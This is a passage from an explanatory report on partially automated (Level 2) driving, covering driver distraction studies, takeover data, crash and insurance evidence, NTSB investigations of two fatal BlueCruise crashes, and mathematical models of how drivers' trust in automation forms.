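| Secondary tasks, roads | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The shift in gaze is the best supported of these results. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, although only six samples came from roads. Vasta and Biondi found signs that researchers had left contrary results on workload and secondary tasks unpublished, but no such signs for gaze. The overall increase in secondary tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples, and the increase on roads was too small to distinguish from zero.

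Simulator studies probably overstate distraction, because a driver who looks away cannot get hurt. Road experiments may understate it, because in most road studies of workload an experimenter rode in the car, and few people would text much with a researcher beside them. The four-week Volvo trial had no experimenter in the car and found more distraction than the road average, which is some reason to think the average is too low.

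The contrast between simulators and real roads also appears in individual experiments. In the simulator study *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, people looked at roadside billboards for longer with the automation on. They later recognised an average of six billboards, compared with 4.43 after manual driving, and rated their workload as lower with the automation on. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, a study of four cars on real highways, reports no difference between manual and partially automated driving in heart rate, heart-rate variability or detection responses. A Bayesian analysis strongly favoured the conclusion that there was no effect.

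The participants in that highway study, however, were new to Level 2. The Department for Transport's review of 59 studies noted that this was true of every study that found drivers as engaged with the system on as when driving manually. Curiosity or nerves may keep people watching during their first drives with an unfamiliar system, so these null results are much better evidence about new users than about owners in their second year.

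Some experienced users do watch the road. The Department for Transport cites a study in which Tesla owners kept their eyes on it 89 per cent of the time with Autopilot engaged. How dangerous the remaining 11 per cent is, between six and seven minutes in every hour, depends on whether drivers look away in short glances or long ones. Drivers report monitoring the road somewhat less when the system is on. In a survey of Level 2 users, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, 79 per cent said they always monitored the road when driving manually, and 62 per cent said they always did with the system on.

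In a rapid review, the Department for Transport concluded that drivers using Level 2 systems were less attentive and less aware of their surroundings than manual drivers, but that the evidence on engagement and workload was mixed. It described a Swedish motorway study in which the system made drivers sleepier at night but had little or no effect by day. The review left out 43 eligible papers, and only one of its studies took place in Britain, compared with 27 in the United States. The Department also warned policymakers against relying too heavily on the findings when considering newer systems that start manoeuvres by themselves.

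### When drivers step in

Most of these studies observe people while the system is working, but Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, looked at the moments when assistance ended. Their dataset has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip shows ten seconds before and after the system switched off. They set aside turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers in ordinary lane keeping or car following.

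In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. The median gap between the two was only 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake commonly switches a system off, so the figure is weak evidence of how far ahead drivers were thinking.

Wang and Zhou then examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still catching up with a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second gives three seconds. In 78.5 per cent of cases, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

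That sounds as if drivers act too late, but part of it is geometry. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how hard the car brakes relative to the one ahead, time to collision stops falling only when

b > c²/s.

In the example, that means braking at more than 3.3 metres per second squared, which is fairly firm. If a driver has responded promptly but is still pressing the brake pedal down, the time to collision keeps falling for a moment. The data also can't show what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

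Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking over from the car, and compared it with how the assisted car approached the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to end assistance when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted a person would. This suggests that at least some drivers notice when the car brakes later than they would.

The dataset does not record where the drivers were looking. It also includes only takeovers, so it omits cases in which a driver failed to notice a problem and no harm resulted. Many of the takeovers came from volunteers who had installed openpilot, a third-party driver-assistance system, and who may know more about automation than most car buyers.

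### Does Level 2 reduce crashes?

From early insurance data, the Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses, although the institute did not know how. In later results reported by CleanTechnica (2024), claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 per cent lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction.

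BMW and Mini cars showed a different pattern. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that the same type of claim fell 13 per cent with automatic braking and 25 per cent with a package that added adaptive cruise control. A more advanced package that included lane centring did about as well as the second. If any part of Level 2 helped in these cars, it was probably the speed control, not the steering.

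Insurance claims give only a rough measure of how these systems affect safety. Work Truck notes that HLDI's data come from insurers covering 85 per cent of American private cars, but do not record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Suppose that one claim in ten comes from a motorway, that drivers use the system for half of their motorway driving, and that it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on. Total claims would fall by only 1 per cent, which would be hard to detect, as would a rise of the same size if the system caused crashes instead.

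Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, tried to avoid this problem by using police reports on the same Nissan and BMW models. IIHS says she used data from 17 states for 2013 to 2022, counted only the rear-end and lane-departure crashes that Level 2 might prevent, and analysed motorways separately. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with none of the features, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 54 per cent fewer. Edmunds reports that the reductions were even larger for cars with partial automation.

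IIHS nevertheless concluded that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond features such as automatic braking. Its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", AutoInformed reports. The two findings are compatible, because Cicchino also did not know whether the system was on in any of the crashes. She compared cars with and without the system, and these may also differ in their other equipment and their buyers. A lower crash rate is better evidence that Level 2 improves safety if it appears mainly on the roads where people use the system.

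The studies also cover BMWs from 2013 to 2017 and Nissans from 2017 to 2019. They provide no good evidence that those systems made driving safer, but they cannot show whether the systems in cars sold in 2026 do.

### The case for supervised systems

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that a supervised system should be safer than a person driving unaided. People already do other things at the wheel, as the Volvo drivers did for 10 to 19 per cent of their manual driving, and a car that holds its lane and distance may protect them while they do. CleanTechnica reports that drivers with adaptive cruise control follow at longer distances and change lanes less often. In principle, lane centring could also prevent drifting, whereas older systems step in only once the car has started to drift.

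The more distracted a driver becomes, the more protection the car must provide. Suppose a distracted driver is three times as likely to crash as an attentive one. Group C in the Volvo trial was distracted for 15.2 per cent of its manual driving and 31.8 per cent of its time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The system would then have to cut crash risk by about 20 per cent just to offset the extra distraction. That is plausible for a good system, but nobody has shown that the Volvo or any other Level 2 car achieves it.

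Tesla executives have said that Full Self-Driving, which requires supervision in customers' cars, is up to ten times safer than a human driver. A Reuters investigation, summarised in Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, found that the company had compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, that comparison would make an average car look five times safer than it is. Tesla had also compared its cars with an American fleet that is much older on average and lacks many newer safety features.

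Road type can distort such comparisons too. Motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets, so a system that people use mostly on motorways will look safe compared with the average for all roads. Missing reports can also distort them, because minor crashes often aren't reported to the police, and a crash counts against a Level 2 system only if someone records that it was on. In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claim or requested the underlying data, and urged it to strengthen its reporting rules.

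Tesla has used similar figures in Europe. Carscoops reports that a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators Full Self-Driving could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures were based on American data and the assumption that Teslas using the system replaced every vehicle on the road. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures" before deciding whether to approve the system.

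## What happens when the car fails without a warning?

When a Level 2 system fails silently, only the driver can prevent a crash. The driver has to be looking at the road, see the hazard, realise that the car will not respond, decide to step in, and brake or steer in time. A lapse at any one of these steps can cause a crash.

Looking away is the most obvious lapse, and the drivers in two fatal American crashes in 2024 were probably looking at screens. But in test-track experiments, some drivers kept their eyes on the road and still hit an object because they expected the car to deal with it.

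### An object in plain sight

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 Volvo employees on a closed track in Sweden. None of the employees worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved round an object in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or a car-shaped balloon.

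In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), drivers could glimpse the object more than ten seconds ahead, before the lead car hid it again. When the lead car swerved, the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object.

In the first experiment, 30 people got no reminders to watch the road. They were told that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object, so nobody could crash. Only one person steered before the car braked.

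In the other two experiments, with 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. These drivers knew more about its limits. Sixteen read a two-page manual, and 60 took a half-hour class that covered objects the car would not detect. All 76 were reminded if they looked away too much, and 30 were also reminded to keep their hands on the wheel. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object.

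| Preparation | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but a moderate benefit could go undetected in groups this small. Holding the wheel did not guarantee a response, since seven of the nine people who crashed in the last group had their hands on it beforehand.

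An earlier failure did not put every driver on guard either. Halfway through the drive, the cars of the 16 drivers who had read the manual drifted into the next lane. Six of them did nothing, and 15 minutes later five of the 16 hit the bag.

### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues explain these crashes as an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to deal with a hazard and it does not. They compare it to two players who each leave a ball to the other. On this account, the driver sees the hazard but does not realise that they need to intervene.

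On the test track, drivers who waited to see whether the car would brake had very little time to act. Hard braking from 70 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 24 metres. A driver who sees the object from 60 metres away therefore has 36 metres, or just under two seconds, to start braking. In the first experiment, the car began to brake about 39 metres from the object. A driver who waited until that point had 15 metres left, or 0.8 seconds. Steering round the object leaves slightly more time.

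The drivers' own explanations fit this. Of the 16 people who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act. One at first expected the car to stop, but "when I was going to brake it was too late". Drivers who crashed rated their trust that the car could handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did these things later, and some never touched the wheel. The balloon car surprised people sooner than the rubbish bag did, but they did not reach for the wheel or steer any sooner. This suggests that much of the delay came after they noticed something was wrong.

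The explanation is uncertain, partly because the drivers rated their trust after the event, when anyone who had just hit a balloon had a motive to say they trusted the car. The drivers also had a safety driver in the back seat, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. None of the experiments included a group driving manually, so nobody knows how many attentive drivers would have hit the object without automation.

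Where drivers looked and what they noticed also mattered more than the phrase "eyes on threat" in the paper's title suggests. Among drivers who had taken the class, 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the object. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, although their eyes had been pointing towards it when it first came into view. Some of these drivers may have looked at the object without seeing it. Victor and colleagues think a wrong prediction is the better explanation, but say that this remains to be tested.

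### Did the reminders help?

The reminders did change where people looked. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers who received reminders had their eyes on the road 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for drivers who did not. Some of that difference may have come from the fuller instructions that the drivers with reminders also received.

The experiments cannot show whether reminders prevent crashes, because the car braked for everyone in the group without reminders, leaving no crash rate to compare with the 28 per cent. Many drivers were unprepared despite having both reminders and training, but the combination may still have prevented some crashes.

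A newer simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, includes a comparison with manual driving, which the Volvo experiments lack. When a hazard developed, drivers using the hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, than when they drove themselves. Automation made little difference to when they first looked at the hazard. One event showed a difference, but this may be due to chance, according to the paper.

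Moving the hands back to the wheel could account for some of that delay, but probably not most of it, because in the Volvo experiments drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no sooner than the others. Both sets of results suggest that automation slows people down between seeing a hazard and acting on it.

### San Antonio: one second in five

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode.

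On the evening of 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford, was travelling along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), where the limit was 70 mph. A Honda was stopped in its lane. The road was straight and lit, traffic was light, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had already changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died in the collision.

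A camera on the Ford's steering column tracked the driver's gaze, and the system alerted him if he looked away for five continuous seconds. It did so 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, so by the second alert he had been looking away since about the time the Honda came into view. The NTSB recovered the gaze record itself for the last five seconds. The distances in the table below are calculated from the car's speed.

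| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash. The screen was probably showing directions to a charging station, and none of his looks at it reached the two-second limit in NHTSA's guidelines. But a car at 74.7 mph covers about 67 metres in two seconds and needs about 70 metres to stop under hard braking. Only one of his glances at the road left room to stop. It began 120 metres from the Honda and lasted 0.4 seconds. By the next glance, he might still have steered round the Honda, but braking could only have made the impact less severe.

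A glance that short is often not enough to see a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 per cent of the time. On a dark road, a driver also has to watch a stopped vehicle long enough to see it growing larger before they can tell it is not moving.

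Yet the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive and gave no alert in the last five seconds, because the same short glances restarted its five-second timer. Any detected look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds was enough, so a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without triggering an alert.

The driver had bought the car new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

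### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before it hit the Elantra. The drivers of both stationary cars died. One was standing on the road, and the other was getting out of his car.

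The monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds, but a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen, because its camera sits below the top of the wheel and cannot see above it.

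Like the people in the Volvo experiments, this driver appeared to have her eyes forward and did not respond. The NTSB thinks she was more likely using her phone, but could not confirm this. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never had access to the phone itself.

She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. Because of her speed, the stationary cars could have been in view for only about five seconds, instead of nearly eight. She may have had even less time to see them, because a car ahead of her had swerved round them shortly before and may have blocked her view.

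### Why didn't the cars brake?

The Mach-E's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h), unless its sensors have already detected them moving. Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph. Between those speeds, only the separate emergency braking system could stop the car for a stationary vehicle. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph threshold.

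Emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either. The Philadelphia car detected the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Emergency braking requires a confidence of 5.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to recognise a stopped vehicle with enough confidence at high speed and at night. At long range, sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stationary vehicles, which would make the car brake for no reason. Ford described its balance between missed hazards and false alarms as "consistent with the industry".

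That argument is fair when the driver is watching the road, but weaker when the system lets people take their hands off the wheel and counts a 0.2-second glance as attention. An owner who has felt the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months has little reason to suspect that it responds differently to a stopped car. One driver in the Volvo experiments similarly trusted the car because it had braked for the lead car throughout the trip.

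Better emergency braking could make these crashes much less severe. From September 2029, an American standard will require most new cars to avoid stopped vehicles at up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that only just meets the standard at 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it were travelling at 74 mph and started braking at the same distance. In the crash data the NTSB cites, that lower impact speed reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

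The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, which it linked to distraction and overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed the Ford's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's driver may also have contributed, because his blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped. In Philadelphia, the probable cause also included the driver's impairment, and the contributing factors were her speed and Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to its speed-limit system. That system is optional, and even when it is on, drivers can set it to allow 20 mph above the speed limit.

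### What can a crash report prove?

Crash reports give their strongest evidence about how the car behaved. The Ford data show that BlueCruise was on, that nobody braked, and that short glances reset the timer. Anyone with the same model could repeat the phone test.

Overreliance is harder to prove. Under Moray and Inagaki's test, people are complacent if they check less often than they should, and the San Antonio gaze record meets that test. But people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, and investigators can't rerun the trip without BlueCruise. A drunk driver holding a phone at three in the morning might have crashed in any car.

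In several earlier cases, the NTSB inferred that drivers had disengaged from the fact that they did not respond to an obvious hazard. One was the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal Level 2 crash it investigated. Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Volvo experiments are a reason for caution about this inference, since a driver who fails to respond may have been looking at the hazard and waiting for the car to act. The evidence of disengagement is more direct for the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, because the driver was playing a game on his phone.

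Investigators also need to establish who was in control. They found that the driver in a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, had overridden the system, which drivers do by using a pedal or the steering wheel. A crash that follows an override is not a silent failure, even if the system was on moments earlier. By contrast, the Philadelphia car's records show no override before impact, and the San Antonio driver touched neither pedal in the last five seconds.

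Records of this kind are often missing. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved no data about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, although police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. American rules do not require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the NTSB could not have found out without Ford's help.

Crash counts are also a poor guide to which systems are safer. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents to NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB contacted it a month later. The database also leaves out every case where a driver noticed a failure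 and braked in time, so it cannot be used to measure how often supervision works.

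## How does trust in an automated car form, and is it accurate?

In the Volvo test-track experiments, drivers who hit the object reported more trust in the car than drivers who avoided it. This kind of trust grows mostly from trips on which nothing goes wrong, which provide very little information about rare failures, so drivers can become confident in a car long before they have good evidence that it is reliable.

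### What people base their trust on

The most widely used account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that also drew on studies of trust between people. It describes three kinds of information on which trust can be based. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it does it. A driver gets this information by, for example, feeling the car slow smoothly behind traffic a hundred times. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation, which includes knowing that the sensors can mistake a bridge for a stopped car. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the person is using it as they intended, which includes knowing that it is only for motorways.

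Trust between people often begins with performance and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives, but with machines the order can be reversed. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators at first trusted the automation largely because of a description they had read of its purpose. A car buyer is in a similar position, having encountered the brand name and sales pitch before driving the car.

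Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in a later paper, also called *Trust in automation*, and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as whether it is raining or how confident the driver feels. Learned trust comes first from what the person has heard about the particular system and then from using it.

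The boundary between the last two layers is blurred, because drivers learn about a car from particular situations. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) criticises the model for this and proposes a simpler split between expectations before use and adjustment during use.

Trusting people can still be good supervisors of automation. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but present this as an idea to test.

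### What would accurate trust look like?

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead people to use a system where they should not, and distrust can lead them to reject one that would help. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

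Calibration alone is not enough, so Lee and See added two other properties. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A driver who rates their trust at 6 out of 7 both for a car that fails weekly and for one that fails once a decade has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A Mach-E driver with specific trust might rely on BlueCruise to follow moving traffic at 75 mph but not to stop for a stationary car. That driver's trust would change several times within a trip, and one overall rating could not show whether that trust was accurate.

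Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. People who use a system see it work and trust it more, while people who avoid it learn little about it. This matters particularly for systems that steer and brake, because a driver has to hand over control to see them work. Two drivers who start with slightly different attitudes may therefore end up with very different levels of trust. Lee and See also point out that people check highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

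### A formula for trust

John Lee and Neville Moray made one of the first mathematical models of trust in 1992, from an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The model predicts trust from its previous level, how well the plant is performing and whether a fault has occurred. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × performance − c × fault

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of a change in trust carries over from one run to the next. If a is 0.7, a fault that immediately lowers trust by 10 points leaves it 7 points lower one run later and 4.9 points lower the run after that. Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of faults were spread over several trials, and that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on their trust in the controller combined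 with their confidence in themselves. According to Lee and See, a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance on the automation.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, took a different approach, in which a person keeps a running tally of good and bad experiences. The good experiences add up to α and the bad ones to β, and the predicted level of trust is

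trust = α/(α + β).

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The starting values of α and β represent the person's attitude before using the system. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different, usually larger, weight to β.

The values in the example below are illustrative. The driver starts at α = 2 and β = 2, a success has a weight of 1, and a failure has a weight of 20.

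| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trip | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 100 successes | 102 | 2 | 0.98 |
| After one failure | 102 | 22 | 0.82 |
| After 50 more successes | 152 | 22 | 0.87 |

One failure undoes much of the trust that 100 successes built. The driver would then need 1,020 successes for trust to return to 0.98. Much of this is because failures have a larger weight than successes, but trust at 0.98 also has almost no room to rise. Even with equal weights, the next failure would lower trust about 50 times as much as the next success would raise it.

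The effect of a failure also depends on how many successes came before it. The same failure would lower trust from 0.86 to 0.35 after 10 successes, but from 0.9998 to 0.998 after 10,000. So the model predicts that an experienced driver will hardly react to a failure that would make a beginner switch the system off. That is reasonable if the car never changes, but not if a recent software update introduced the fault. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assumed constant reliability.

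The model also shows why a trust score is not an estimate of reliability. With these weights, trust in a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would eventually settle at 0.83. A score below the system's reliability does not necessarily mean that the driver distrusts or underestimates the system, because a failure can do far more harm than a success does good.

Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people, who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model. It required each person's trust ratings for the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that. It fitted some people badly, including "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and four people who reported almost no trust throughout.

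The test provides little evidence about cars, though, because the drones made mistakes often and participants learned the result of every trial immediately. A car may go years without a serious failure, and its driver may not notice a minor one, so applying the model to rare failures is an extrapolation.

### How trust changes after a failure

In two simulator experiments published in 2019, researchers at Ulm University repeatedly measured people's trust in a car that drove and overtook by itself on a motorway. In the first, 31 people rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Among the 15 whose car worked without a fault, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over seven overtaking manoeuvres. For the other 16, the car malfunctioned about halfway through. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre.

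Takeover requests also lowered trust, even though they are a normal part of how a Level 3 car works. Average trust across all 31 people fell from 5.52 to 5.28 after the first request and returned to 5.52 by the next rating. After a second request near the end of the session, it fell from 5.86 to 5.47, then to 5.27 at the last rating. People may lose patience with repeated requests, but the ratings ended too soon to show whether trust would have recovered more slowly.

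In the second experiment, with 47 people, trust again dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. The dip was not significant among those who had received an explanation of malfunctions beforehand.

Trust recovered quickly after the malfunction, but participants had seen the car handle it safely by alerting the driver, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. That gave them a fair reason to go on trusting it. A driver whose car had failed to brake for a stopped lorry, without warning, might respond very differently.

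*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 26 students, who each received four takeover requests. By the third request, trust had risen by 1.37 points on a seven-point scale among those who began with lower trust, and by 0.69 among those who began with higher trust. Some of the difference may be regression to the mean, because people whose first rating is unusually low tend to give a higher one next time. Every later rating came just after a takeover, so the experiment could not detect a dip and recovery like the one found at Ulm.

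The paper interprets the rise in trust as calibration, but the experiment did not vary the car's reliability. Trust went up and levelled off, which could equally mean that people were moving towards overtrust. To show calibration, researchers would have to test cars of different reliability and check whether people's trust differed accordingly.

*Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that trust rose during short-term use in a simulator and had dropped four months later, though not to its original level. The Beta model doesn't predict this drop, because its tally of experiences doesn't decay over time. Participants may have forgotten good experiences, or heard something in the meantime that changed their minds.

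Trust seems to rise early in real driving too. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control for the first time, on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. They had read about the system's limits in the manual, but their understanding of how it worked no longer included the limits they had not encountered on the road.

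### Why experience cannot reveal rare failures

Suppose that a car has the same small chance, p, of a dangerous failure in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If that chance is below 5 per cent, a spotless record would be surprising, so the driver can rule out that value of p with 95 per cent confidence. The limit comes where

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

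By the statistical rule of three, a driver who has gone 10,000 miles without a failure can rule out only failure rates higher than about one per 3,300 miles.

Human drivers set a much higher standard. In recent years, the United States has had roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles driven and one death for every 80 to 90 million miles. To show that an automated car's dangerous failures are rarer than police-reported crashes, a driver would need to travel 1.5 million miles without a dangerous failure, which would take more than a century at 13,000 miles a year.

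A supervising driver may catch a failure before it causes a crash. But if a car failed once in 3,300 miles and its driver caught nine failures out of ten, it would still crash about once in 33,000 miles, or 15 times as often as the American average for police-reported crashes. Driving 10,000 miles without a failure could not rule out that failure rate. The driver in the San Antonio crash had driven his car more than 11,000 miles. Even if BlueCruise had been on the whole time and had never failed, those miles would have ruled out only failure rates higher than about one in 3,700 miles.

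Drivers also cannot tell good systems from very good ones. If one car fails every 20,000 miles on average and another every 2 million, about 61 per cent of the first car's drivers would see no failure in 10,000 miles, compared with 99.5 per cent of the second car's drivers. Most drivers in both groups would have the same experience, although the second car is a hundred times more reliable. In Lee and See's terms, trust based on personal experience has very poor resolution when systems are this reliable.

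Counting miles also overstates how much a driver has learned about the system, because it assumes that every mile tests the system equally. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has met. Ten thousand miles in light traffic may not include a single stopped car in the lane. Even if the automated car has met five stopped cars and braked for them all, its long-run miss rate could still be 45 per cent, since a car with that rate would brake for five in a row about one time in twenty.

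Drivers can also learn from other people. The model in *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta approach so that people also update their trust based on what teammates report. If 1,000 owners each drove 10,000 miles without a dangerous failure, their combined record would rule out failures more frequent than one in about 3.3 million miles. But this holds only if every owner notices and reports failures, and if all the cars run the same software on similar roads. The *TIP* model also assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which people on owners' forums and carmakers in their advertisements may not do.

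Experience is more useful for learning about common failures than rare ones. Drivers can learn where the car brakes late or loses the lane, and trust it less there. For failures they have never seen, they depend on what someone else tells them.

### Questionnaires, gaze and reliance

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from what people say about it, where they look, and how much they rely on the system. Each of these measures can change for reasons other than trust.

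| Measure | What it records | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude a person reports | Wording of the questions, hindsight after a failure |
| Gaze | Where the person looks from moment to moment | Traffic, displays, instructions, boredom |
| Reliance | What the person leaves to the system | Fatigue, workload, self-confidence, alerts |

Questionnaires are the most direct measure of trust, but they interrupt the drive or come after it. There is also no standard for matching their scores to the car's capability, such as what failure rate should correspond to a trust rating of 6 out of 7.

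A driver's gaze can be recorded continuously and used as a sign of trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites a 2016 study by Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between how much people said they trusted an automated car and how often they monitored it. But people also look away for reasons other than trust. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. With the automation on, participants looked for longer at the car's tablet display, which showed how well the car could perceive its surroundings and what was coming up. A nervous driver therefore had as much reason to look at it as a trusting one.

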